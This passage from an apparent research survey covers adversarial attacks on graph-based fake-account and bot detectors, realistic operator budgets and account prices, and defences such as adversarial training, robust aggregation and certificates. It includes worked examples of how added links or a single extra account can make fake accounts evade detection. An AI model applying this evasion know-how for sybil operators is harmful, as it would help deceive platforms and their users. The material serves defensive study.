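Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos, in *oddball*, took a different approach, which looks for accounts whose neighbourhoods break the usual statistical patterns of the graph. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, explain the main one. Let $N_i$ be the number of neighbours of account $i$, and let $E_i$ be the number of links among the account and its neighbours. In many networks, $E_i$ is roughly proportional to $N_i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. OddBall fits this curve to the whole graph and gives each account the score

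$$S_i=\frac{\max(E_i,\hat E_i)}{\min(E_i,\hat E_i)}\,\ln\!\left(|E_i-\hat E_i|+1\right),$$

where $\hat E_i$ is the number of links that the curve predicts. An account gets a high score if its neighbours have unusually few links to each other, so that it looks like the centre of a star, or unusually many. On Renren, sybils looked like stars, because fewer than one pair among their first 50 friends knew each other.

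Ordinary-looking links can defeat this test because the score measures only the distance from the usual pattern. Suppose the curve is $\hat E=N^{1.2}$, and a fake account has 20 friends who don't know each other.

| Change | $N$ | $E$ | Predicted $E$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 36.4 | 5.2 |
| Remove 8 friends | 12 | 12 | 19.7 | 3.6 |
| Add 8 links between friends | 20 | 28 | 36.4 | 2.9 |
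| Add 16 links between friends | 20 | 36 | 36.4 | 0.3 |

Adding links between an account's friends works better than removing friends, and 16 such links make the account look almost perfectly normal. FRAUDAR behaves differently because fake accounts' follows outside their group never lower the group's density.

BinarizedAttack automates the search for such changes. It tries to lower the scores of a set of target accounts by changing at most $B$ edges anywhere in the graph. This is a poisoning attack, since every changed edge also slightly moves the curve that OddBall fits. For each pair of accounts, the program stores a number between 0 and 1 and rounds it to decide whether to change that pair's edge. It measures the effect on the targets using the rounded numbers, which avoids fractional edges, but uses gradients to adjust the unrounded ones. A penalty on the stored numbers keeps the number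 of changed edges low.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on samples of about 1,000 nodes from three real networks and on two artificial graphs, choosing targets from the 50 accounts with the highest scores. With 10 targets, changing less than 2% of the edges cut their total score by up to 90%. With 30 targets, the attack needed to change less than 5% of the edges. Each target took an average of about 4 changes in a network of Bitcoin traders, 5 among bloggers, and 9 in a network of Wikipedia votes. A simpler greedy search also achieved large reductions, so much of the damage seems to come from OddBall's sensitivity rather than from the new method. Fitting the curve with a method that gives less weight to outliers helped only slightly.

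These results probably overstate what a sybil operator could do. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole graph and can tamper with the data as the defender collects it, adding or removing links between any two accounts. A real operator can't make two strangers become friends, so they couldn't create most of the links in the example. The operator could instead befriend people who already know each other, as the socialbots on Facebook did when they approached friends of friends, but those people would have to accept.

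The attack also worked against two other detectors, GAL and ReFeX, without using their inner workings. For each one, Zhu and colleagues took accounts that the detector had flagged as anomalous, altered the graph to lower those accounts' OddBall scores, and ran the detector on the result. But they had used OddBall scores to create both detectors' training labels, so it is not surprising that the attack transferred. *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022) extends the approach to detectors based on GCNs. It plans the changes on a linear surrogate, then tests the altered graph on six fraud detectors that the attacker can't inspect.

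### Learned detectors and camouflaged neighbours

The methods above use a fixed rule for what is suspicious. A GNN learns what is suspicious from labelled examples and can combine many signals, but camouflage can affect both the attributes and the neighbours that it averages. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, designed CARE-GNN to handle both. One of their test datasets links Yelp reviews by the same author, as well as reviews of the same business that have the same star rating or were posted in the same month. In such a graph, many of a fake review's neighbours are genuine, so averaging over all of them would hide it.

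CARE-GNN therefore chooses which neighbours to include. A small network first uses each node's own attributes to estimate how likely the node is to be fraudulent. The model then keeps the neighbours whose estimates are closest to the node's own, and learns by trial and error what share to keep for each kind of link. It outperformed ordinary GNNs on the Yelp data and on Amazon reviewers. However, the filter depends on those estimates, so if a fake account's attributes make it look genuine, the filter will tend to keep its genuine neighbours and discard the fake ones. The tests used fraud that was already in the datasets, so they did not include fraudsters adapting to the filter.

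Facebook's Deep Entity Classification relies less on an account's own attributes and more on summaries of the properties and behaviour of the accounts and groups around it, including indirect connections (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021). An operator can choose an account's stated age but can't easily control the average age of its friends, or how many groups those friends have joined. The model learns first from many unreliable automatic labels and then from a small number of careful human ones. Facebook estimated that the system reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what its other methods achieved. Outsiders can't check this estimate, but it is better evidence than a test on a fixed dataset because real operators had the chance to respond.

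These results count accounts or reviews, but some fake reviews do more harm than others. In *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) measure the practical effect of an attack by estimating how much the surviving fake reviews raise a business's revenue. Reviews from "elite" Yelp accounts count for more because they influence customers more. Suppose a seller posts eight ordinary fake reviews and two elite ones, each with five times the effect of an ordinary one. A detector that removes only the eight ordinary reviews catches 80% of the fakes but leaves 10/18, or 56%, of the effect.

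Nash-Detect treats detection as a game. The spammer chooses a mixture of five attack strategies to maximise the attack's practical effect, and the defender adjusts the weights of five detectors, including FRAUDAR, to minimise it. The two sides take turns until the defender's weights work well against any mixture of the five strategies. In tests on three sets of Yelp reviews, this limited the practical effect of all such mixtures, but the method gives no guarantee against strategies outside these five.

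A detector can also fail because some of its training labels are wrong. In *Trustworthy Graph Learning*, Lai (2025) studied GraphRfi, a recommendation system designed to limit the influence of fake users. GraphRfi remained vulnerable to Lai's attack, MetaC, which adds fake users and uses gradients to choose their ratings. Lai attributes this to the system's fraud detector, which is trained as if its labels were correct, although correct labels are hard to obtain in practice. If a platform labels fake users it has not yet noticed as genuine, the detector will learn that ratings like theirs are normal.

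Lai's alternative, PDR, treats each label as uncertain. It starts with a probability that each user is fake, updates it from the user's behaviour, and gives suspected fakes less weight in the recommendations. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan warn that datasets can contain far fewer fake accounts than real ones. Wrong labels then matter more, because even a few mislabelled, well-camouflaged accounts could be a noticeable share of the fakes.

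## What can an attacker achieve with only its own accounts?

Many of the attacks described so far could change any edge in the graph, including a friendship between two users the attacker doesn't control. Someone who runs fake accounts can't do that. But new accounts are so cheap that a budget of a few dozen changes may greatly understate what a real operator can do.

### What an operator controls and sees

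| Part of the formal attack | Position of someone who runs fake accounts |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Control over their own profiles and posts, but not over an account's age |
| Follows made by their own accounts | Free to add or remove, up to the platform's limits |
| Follows and friendships from genuine users | Need the other person's consent |
| Links between two genuine users | No control |
| The graph | Can collect the public part, but not refused requests or logins |
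| The model | Hidden, except that some accounts get banned |
| The labels | Know which accounts are their own and can guess that most others are genuine |

An operator who runs $k$ of the $n$ accounts on a platform controls $k(n-1)$ of the $n(n-1)$ possible follows, a share of $k/n$. With 200 accounts among a million, that share is only 0.02%, but it includes every follow the operator's own accounts make.

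How much an attacker can achieve with only its own accounts depends on which links the detector uses. If the detector averages over the accounts a user follows, the attacker chooses every neighbour in the average. If it averages over a user's followers, the attacker can add only its other accounts, and anyone else must choose to follow. If it counts only mutual follows, every link to a genuine user needs that user's consent, though the attacker can still remove any link alone. A model that treats all edges as undirected helps the attacker because an unreturned follow has the same effect as a mutual one.

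### Links with different costs

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, took some of these limits into account by giving each edge its own cost. They attacked detectors that spread suspicion along links, mainly one called LinLBP. It gives each known fake account a starting score $q_u=\theta$, each known genuine account $-\theta$, and every other account 0. It then repeatedly updates all the scores:

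$$p_u=q_u+w\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{friends of }u}p_v .$$

Here $w$ is a small weight, the same for every link. The detector labels an account genuine if its final score is negative. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost changes that make the scores of 100 chosen fake accounts negative, with at most 20 changed edges per account. As in projected gradient descent, the attacker's program works with fractions of an edge and then rounds them to whole edges.

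In the most realistic version, Wang and Gong assigned a cost of 1 to changing a link between two fake accounts, 10 to changing one between a fake account and a hijacked genuine account, and 100 to changing one between a fake account and any other genuine user. They chose these numbers only for illustration, and assumed that the attacker had hijacked 100 genuine accounts.

The table shows the share of randomly chosen fake accounts that escaped detection. LinLBP had caught all of them before the attack.

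| Network | Random changes | Cut links to fakes, then link to random genuine users | Optimised, equal costs | Optimised, costs of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4% | 39% | 78% | 60% |
| Enron emails | 6% | 67% | 100% | 89% |
| Epinions reviewers | 3% | 73% | 98% | 92% |
| Twitter | 2% | 40% | 85% | 82% |

The Twitter row is the most informative because its fakes were actual accounts that Twitter had suspended. In the other three networks, the fakes were copies of the genuine users and their links.

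Realistic costs made the attack less effective, but it still did considerable harm. On Twitter, it changed 1,855 edges at a total cost of 26,550, or about 14 per edge. At that average, at most 13% of the changes can have involved genuine users whose accounts the attacker had not hijacked. The 82% figure therefore describes an attacker who has also hijacked 100 accounts, and someone with only their own accounts would probably achieve less.

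The choice of links made a large difference, probably because LinLBP adds up scores instead of averaging them. For example, with $w=0.1$, a fake account with four fake friends that each score 0.3 gets a score of 0.12, so the detector flags it. A link to an obscure genuine user with a score of −0.1 lowers this only to 0.11, but a link to a well-connected one with a score of −2 lowers it to −0.08, and the account passes. This ignores the account's own effect on its friends. An edge in the Twitter network is a mutual follow, so the well-connected user would have to follow the fake account back.

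The network contained 18 million attack edges, about 124 for each suspended account, so getting some genuine users to follow back was evidently not hard. But an operator can't choose which users follow back, and the optimised attack depends on specific people doing so.

Limited knowledge was less of an obstacle. On the Epinions network, an attacker who knew only 20% of the genuine users did almost as well as one who knew the whole graph. The attacker could also use a sample of their own fakes and some accounts they assumed to be genuine in place of the detector's training labels. The attack's changes to the graph also worked against other detectors, though less well against a GCN. In a test on Facebook with a connected group of fakes, the GCN missed 5% of them before the attack and 54% after it. Nettack, which targets GCNs, caused the GCN to miss 64%, but LinLBP missed only 22% under Nettack.

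### One extra account

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack that needs nobody's consent. To hide a bot, the attacker opens one new account, which has no followers and follows only the bot or one of the bot's neighbours. The attacker doesn't know the detector, so they train a surrogate on a labelled social network and use it to choose the new account's attributes and which account it follows. The attack should also keep the new account from looking like a bot.

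Four GNNs misclassified about 95% of the target bots as human after the attack on Cresci-2015, a dataset of 5,301 Twitter accounts. The next table gives the figures for samples from TwiBot-22, a larger and newer dataset. In the third column, the new account copies the target's internal representation.

| Detector | Optimised account and link | Copy of the target | Optimised account, random link |
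|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.8% |
| HGT | 89.4% | 84.4% | 86.5% |
| Simple-HGN | 74.9% | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| R-GCN | 73.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

Choosing the link carefully worked little better than choosing it at random, although the random links also went to the target or its neighbours. Optimising the attributes made no real difference to the target's chances against two of the four detectors. It mainly helped the new account avoid detection. The detectors flagged it in 3% to 13% of cases, compared with 27% to 39% for a copy.

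One possible explanation is that a single new neighbour is enough to change a detector's output. R-GCN, for example, averages an account's neighbours separately for each kind of link, so a new neighbour determines the whole average if it is the only one with that kind of link. But the detectors may also have missed many of these bots before the attack. Wang and colleagues count every target labelled human as a success and don't report how many were already labelled human in the unaltered graph. Only about 9% of the accounts in their TwiBot-22 samples were bots, and a detector trained on such unbalanced data can easily miss many of them. The success rates are therefore an upper limit on what the extra account achieved.

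The new accounts were also not very lifelike. They had no text, because turning the optimised numbers back into sentences was too difficult. Their attributes could include up to 40,000 posts in at most 100 active days, or 400 a day. They could also list up to 5,000 followed accounts when the graph showed only one, a contradiction that a platform would notice if it compared the two.

### Two hundred accounts

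In *ROBCTRL*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied an operator with a larger group of bots. Their program, RoBCtrl, controls 200 accounts: 100 simple automated ones, 50 with fuller profiles and more connections, and 50 that imitate real people. A diffusion model creates the imitations by adding random noise to a real user's attributes and then removing it, which produces a slightly different user.

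RoBCtrl is an evasion attack that can only add links between these accounts and others. A separate learning program, or agent, controls each type of bot and chooses which of its accounts to link to each target. The agents learn by trial and error, receiving +1 if a surrogate GCN misclassifies the target after the links are added and −1 if it does not. After training, RoBCtrl adds the new links to the graph that the real detector examines.

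The table shows detection accuracy before and after the attack. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GraphSAGE uses a random sample of neighbours, and APPNP spreads its predictions through the graph using a form of PageRank.

| | TwiBot-20 | Cresci-15 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added links | 9,100 (4% of existing links) | 2,100 (15%) | 6,000 (0.35%) |
| GCN | 79.1% → 71.9% | 91.8% → 63.2% | 78.5% → 76.1% |
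| GAT | 85.5% → 54.1% | 92.0% → 48.2% | 73.0% → 72.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4% → 84.0% | 95.1% → 56.6% | 85.7% → 83.4% |
| APPNP | 76.2% → 65.1% | 94.6% → 49.3% | 83.7% → 77.1% |

These budgets are modest for an operator, since 9,100 links are only about 46 per bot. In some cases, simple bots alone could cause most of the damage. With only the automated accounts, RoBCtrl reduced GAT's accuracy on TwiBot-20 to 59.5%.

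GraphSAGE lost little on TwiBot-20. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its random sampling, which leaves out many of the false links. But sampling also leaves out genuine links, and GraphSAGE lost 39 points on Cresci-15, so sampling is not a reliable protection.

In the main test, none of the six detectors lost more than 6.6 points of accuracy on MGTAB, but this is weak evidence that a dense network is safe. MGTAB has 1.7 million links among 10,199 accounts, so a few added links should matter less. However, the budget was also much smaller relative to the existing links, and some of the detectors had little accuracy to lose. About 73% of the accounts are human, so GAT's initial 73.0% was no better than labelling every account human. In another test on the same network, GAT started at 84.4% and lost 12 points to an improved version of RoBCtrl, while APPNP lost 34.

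A loss of accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that more bots were accepted, which is what an operator wants. RoBCtrl earns the same reward for getting a genuine user flagged as for getting a bot accepted, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two. It is also unclear how much the learning contributed, because the random attack used for comparison added links anywhere in the graph, and no test had the same 200 bots choose their targets at random.

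Yang and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the detector's design or weights. But the attacker does know every account's posts and profile data, all the friendships, and some users' labels. A real attacker could collect much of this from public pages, but platforms can restrict that, and some users hide their connections.

### What the budget costs in money

Most platforms require a phone number for a new account, and sellers offer numbers that can receive the verification message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these prices. Between July 2024 and July 2025, verifying an X or Instagram account cost an average of $0.10 worldwide, so 200 accounts like RoBCtrl's would cost $20. The real cost is probably higher, because attempts to verify American Facebook accounts worked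 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 21%, 200 accounts would take about 950 attempts and cost up to $95 if the buyer paid for failed attempts.

Prices varied much more by country. The average across platforms was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The same 200 verifications would cost $52 at the US price and $986 at the Japanese price. Rules on phone numbers can therefore reduce how many accounts an attacker can afford without changing the detector, although an operator can often register an account in one country and use it in another.

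Finished accounts can be even cheaper. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found average prices of about one euro cent on Instagram and X and nine cents on Facebook. They also bought 17,442 comments on adverts for €121, less than a cent each. In a 2019 test by NATO StratCom COE, the research centre that published their study, €300 bought 5,100 followers along with tens of thousands of likes, comments and views, so the followers cost at most six cents each.

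At these prices, money hardly limits the number of new accounts or the number of links they make. A realistic $\Delta$ for these changes could run into the thousands. Accounts also have to survive, however. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that platforms had removed an average of 50% of the accounts that delivered their purchases within five weeks, with 82% removed on X and only 4% on TikTok. At X's rate, an operator who wanted 200 accounts left after five weeks would need to start with about 1,100. That would still cost only about $110 in verifications, but replacing accounts also means losing their links and history. (Accounts that sell engagement are probably easier to catch than ones that do nothing suspicious.)

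The difficulty of getting a link from a genuine user depends on whether the attack needs a particular person. In the 2011 experiment with automated Facebook accounts, one friendship took about five requests to strangers, or about two to people who already shared a friend with the account. If any genuine user will do, treating such a link as 100 times harder to get than a link between two fakes seems excessive. But if the attack requires one particular person, who may never accept, even a factor of 100 may be too low.

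Buying followers doesn't solve this problem. An optimised attack needs specific links, but a customer usually can't choose who follows the account, and many of the followers will be fake. He et al. report that sellers of GitHub stars usually offer them in batches of 50 or 100. Followers who also serve other customers may expose the account to detectors that look for shared activity.

Buying fake stars may not achieve much, even if the purchase escapes detection. Hao He and colleagues found that fake stars helped attract attention to a project for less than two months and then became a liability.

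### Has anyone used an optimised attack?

The fake-account investigations described earlier don't mention any operator who calculated which links would mislead a graph-based detector. The operators used general camouflage instead, such as stolen photos, harmless posts and likes for ordinary pages.

Researchers have studied this question more directly in other areas of security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who collaborated with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise reports no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection on a computer network. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023)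 examined catalogued cases of supposedly real attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, in a few cases against systems in use.

This is only indirect evidence about social platforms. A list of follows doesn't show whether a person or a program chose them, and a successful attack might never be discovered. Operators can also improve their methods without gradients by noticing which accounts get banned and making new ones more like the survivors. That resembles reinforcement learning, but with slower and less reliable feedback.

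Attackers may also have little reason to do anything more sophisticated. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. The same may be true of fake accounts. On TikTok, 96% of the accounts that delivered the purchased engagement were still there five weeks later, so their sellers had little need for an optimised graph attack.

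## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Many fake accounts may evade detection today without an optimised attack, but their operators adapt once a platform starts to catch them. A defence is therefore more useful if it still works against an attacker who understands it. Researchers test this with adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence. Many published defences looked strong mainly because their designers had tested them only against attacks computed on an ordinary GCN.

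### Filtering and repairing the graph

Attacks on graphs like Cora tend to link dissimilar nodes, so a simple defence is to remove such links before training. Jaccard-GCN deletes every link between two nodes whose Jaccard similarity is below a threshold, then trains a GCN on the remaining graph. The Jaccard similarity is the number of words the two nodes share divided by the number of distinct words found in either.

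Suppose the threshold is 0.05, a fake account's profile has six words, and a gardener's has eight. If the profiles share no words, the defence removes the link between the accounts. But if the operator adds one of the gardener's words to the fake profile, the similarity rises to 1/14, or about 0.07, and the link stays.

GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the network, computing the cosine similarity between linked nodes at each layer and reducing or removing the influence of dissimilar neighbours. Pro-GNN instead learns the adjacency matrix. It starts from the observed graph and alternates between training a GCN and adjusting link strengths. Penalties keep the learned graph close to the observed one, limit the number of links, and favour links between similar nodes. Another penalty favours graphs with a few broad patterns, such as groups that link mainly among themselves.

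Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, describe a weakness that many defences share. These defences filter links by a property that distinguishes one attack's false links from genuine ones, so an attacker who knows the property can choose links that pass. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same explanation and points to the alternative of training a detector on links that attacks have generated, instead of relying on a hand-picked property. That may be harder to evade, but it presumably works best if the real attack resembles the ones used in training.

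### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 proposed defences into categories and chose seven, mostly the best known of their kind, before running any experiments. Besides Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, they tested:

- SVD-GCN, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix
- RGCN, which gives less weight to uncertain attributes
- GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data
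- Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median

The researchers built a custom attack for each defence, with access to the model, its weights and the data. Some defences contain steps that give an attacker no useful gradient. For example, a link dropped by a filter has a gradient of zero. The researchers removed or replaced such steps while searching for harmful changes, then tested those changes on the complete defence. They took about half an hour to develop a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days to develop one on SVD-GCN.

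One study measured robustness across many attack budgets as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on a whole network, it counted only the area above the accuracy of a neural network that ignores links, because below that level it would be better to discard the graph. Measured robustness was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks computed on a graph convolutional network (GCN).

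An undefended GCN also has some robustness on this measure, so the defences don't account for all of the remaining 60%. In attacks on the whole network, almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the others did about as well. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attack changed only 2% of the edges. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy, so poor tuning doesn't explain the results. But they mainly used two small citation networks, and GRAND did noticeably better on one than on the other.

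These results seem to conflict with GNNGuard's good scores in a later benchmark. Ngo and colleagues found that changing one edge made a GCN misclassify 13% to 33% of the targeted nodes on Cora, depending on the attack, but made GNNGuard misclassify only 6% to 10%. Most of those attacks were computed on a surrogate without GNNGuard's filter, so the one change could be an added link that the filter would remove. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting links was especially effective against GNNGuard, probably because a filter can't restore missing links.

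Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly against the defended models and found only marginal differences. This is some evidence for GNNGuard, but they did not test attacks designed to get around a particular defence. A standard gradient attack may get no signal from links that a filter has dropped.

Some designers now test their own defences against adaptive attacks. *RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that generates synthetic graph structures and adds them to the training graph. In one test, a version of Metattack adapted to the defence altered the combined graph at a rate of 25%. On Citeseer, another citation network, RGDM still outperformed SG-GSR, the defence it builds on, by 3.9%. This suggests that the synthetic structures help, but it doesn't show whether either defence beats a model that ignores links.

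### An average that ignores distant neighbours

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, changed how the model combines a node's neighbours. In an ordinary average, a neighbour's influence on the result grows with its distance from the node, whereas methods based on the median give every neighbour equal influence regardless of distance. Median-based methods therefore limit the effect of one false link, but the effects of many still add up.

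Their model, RUNG, removes the pull of distant neighbours completely. It gives the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$W_{ij}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{1}{y_{ij}}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the distance between the two nodes' current representations, adjusted for their numbers of links, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The pull is the weight times the distance. The table shows it for $\gamma=2$, leaving out constant factors.

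| Distance | Ordinary average | Median-based | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

RUNG recalculates these weights in each of its ten layers and mixes each node's own starting representation back in every time.

Hou and colleagues tested it by running projected gradient descent directly against each model. The next table gives the percentage of targeted Cora-ML papers that each model still classified correctly. The attack budget is a percentage of the target's number of links.

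| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| SoftMedian | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

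Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN did little better than the undefended GCN at the smallest attack budget, which agrees with the earlier re-test. RUNG did far better than any of them, but once the attacker could change half as many links as the target had, it was no more accurate than a neural network that ignores links. RUNG kept its advantage longer against attacks on the whole graph. With 20% of the links changed, it classified 71.8% of papers correctly, compared with 65.0% for the neural network that ignores links.

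RUNG gives a link beyond the threshold a weight of exactly zero, which can mislead a gradient attack. Its designers also tried changes computed on other models, and none did more damage than the direct attack, which makes it less likely that the direct attack was simply weak. But the designers ran all these tests themselves, and a test by another team would be better evidence. RUNG also uses attributes to judge distance, so a convincing profile could mislead it, as it could CARE-GNN's filter.

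### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. Each round attacks the current model, then adjusts its weights $\theta$ to classify the attacked graph correctly:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\;\sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget, the sum covers the labelled nodes, and $\ell$ is the loss for one node. This is one of the few defences that have held up for images, but it had seemed to help little on graphs.

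Gosch, Geisler and colleagues found that earlier tests were misleading because the model had access to the clean test nodes and their links during training. A model could therefore memorise the clean graph, ignore any later version, and appear perfectly robust. Earlier studies had also used self-training, in which one model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from them. Most of the robustness that Xu, Chen and colleagues had attributed to adversarial training came from this step, which leaked information about the clean test nodes. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes made a GCN less robust.

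The 2023 team therefore hid the test nodes until after training, which is also closer to the position of a platform that has to judge new accounts. They then replaced the GCN with a more flexible model, GPRGNN:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\beta_k\hat A^kH\right).$$

$H$ contains class scores based on attributes alone, and $\beta_k$ sets how much nodes $k$ steps away count. A GCN fixes the $\beta_k$, but GPRGNN learns them and allows negative values, so training can find a weighting that is hard to disrupt.

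The table shows accuracy before and after an adaptive evasion attack with a 25% budget and the half-degree limit. In Squirrel, linked nodes usually belong to different classes.

| Model | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5% → 48.5% | 72.0% → 45.3% | 42.0% → 15.8% |
| GPRGNN | 83.5% → 57.0% | 74.2% → 50.8% | 40.0% → 28.4% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 83.3% → 74.4% | 73.7% → 70.1% | 37.8% → 33.8% |

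Neither adversarial training nor GPRGNN explains the improvement by itself. On Citeseer, adversarial training raised the GCN's accuracy under attack to only 56.2%, and GPRGNN without adversarial training reached 50.8%. The limit on changes per node also mattered, because when the training attacks had no such limit, GPRGNN learned to ignore the links almost entirely on a small example network.

The method is designed for evasion attacks and assumes a clean training graph. If an operator's false links are already in that graph, training may cause the model to preserve their effect.

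### What the separation principle proves

Adversarial training is expensive because it has to compute a new attack in every round. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the strongest attack on attributes, which makes that search unnecessary under certain assumptions. The model is a GCN without the ReLU functions. The attacker can change every attribute of every node by any amount, as long as the squares of all the changes add up to no more than $B$, and wants to shift the model's outputs as far as possible. One best attack is then

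$$X'-X=\sqrt{B}\;u\,w_1^{\top},\qquad u_i=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_i}{\sum_j\tilde d_j}} .$$

The vector $u$ depends only on the graph and determines how much to change each node. The vector $w_1$ depends only on the trained weights and determines which attributes to change, by giving the combination to which the weights respond most strongly. Because of $u$, a node with 99 links gets changes five times as large as a node with 3, since $\sqrt{100/4}=5$ when self-edges count. This is compatible with the finding that well-connected nodes are harder to fool, because the formula identifies the best places to make changes, and a popular account's attributes reach many other accounts.

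The theorem doesn't cover changes to edges, and shifting the outputs is not the same as causing the most mistakes. For an attacker who controls only some accounts, Mafi and colleagues offer a rule of thumb without a proof. Their result also doesn't guarantee that any defence works.

The defence they derive from it, SepAT, penalises a model during training if its outputs change when the attributes move along this worst direction. Under the strongest version of the matching attack, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on CiteSeer. On PubMed, accuracy rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%, and accuracy without an attack fell by 2.2 percentage points. SepAT trains against the matching attack, and Mafi and colleagues did not test it against adaptive attacks in other directions. Most earlier defences failed when tested against adaptive attacks.

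### Proofs instead of attacks

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one. A robustness certificate rules this out for a single prediction by proving that no changes within a set limit can alter it.

The averaging detector from the discussion of budgets is a simple example. It flags an account if the average is at least 0.5, and two new follows of accounts scoring 0.1 lowered the average only to 0.52. If no account on the platform scores below 0.1, no two edge changes can lower it more, so the flag is certified against any two edge changes. The certificate does not hold if one of the two changes can be to the profile, because a rewritten profile and one follow lowered the average to 0.425.

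The same reasoning works for attributes in a linear GCN. The fake account t had a score of −1, and the model labelled an account genuine only if its score was above zero. If changing one word can raise the score by at most 0.2, five changes can't alter the label. In a full GCN, the effects of separate changes don't just add up, because of the ReLU functions. A certificate can calculate a range for every intermediate value and use these ranges to find the worst case for the final scores. If the original class still scores highest, the prediction is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the ranges may include combinations that no real change could produce.

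Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, note that earlier certificates for GNNs covered either attributes or edges, but not both, and applied to only a few kinds of model. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, sped up the search for a possible attack on the graph's structure by replacing general-purpose solvers with faster partial ones, which can't settle every case by themselves.

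### Voting over random graphs

Bojchevski and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which works with any GNN. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies a given node in each copy, and takes a majority vote. The copies of an attacked graph overlap with those of the original, which limits how far the attack can shift the vote.

Suppose each copy randomly loses 60% of its links and gains none, and 99% of the copies vote "fake". If the operator adds one follow, it will be missing from 60% of the new copies, which are otherwise like the old ones. At least 0.6 × 0.99, or 59%, of the new copies must still vote "fake". After two new follows, the guarantee is only 0.36 × 0.99, or 36%, which is no longer a majority.

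Deleted links are easier to defend against. Suppose the operator removes seven links. All seven were already missing from 0.6⁷, or 2.8%, of the original copies, and copies of the altered graph would have the same distribution as this group. Only 1% of all the original copies were classified as "genuine", so even if all of those were in the group, 64% of the group would still be classified as "fake". The same noise therefore certifies seven deletions but only one addition, which is a weakness because a sybil operator mostly adds links.

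In practice, the noise also adds links, but it has to add very few. Giving every missing link in Cora-ML a 1% chance of appearing would add about 28 random links per paper, although the average paper has only 6. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for adding and deleting. For a GCN's node attributes, a 60% chance of deletion and a 1% chance of addition certified robustness to an average of 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions per node. An older method with a single probability of 10% certified robustness to only 2.0 of either.

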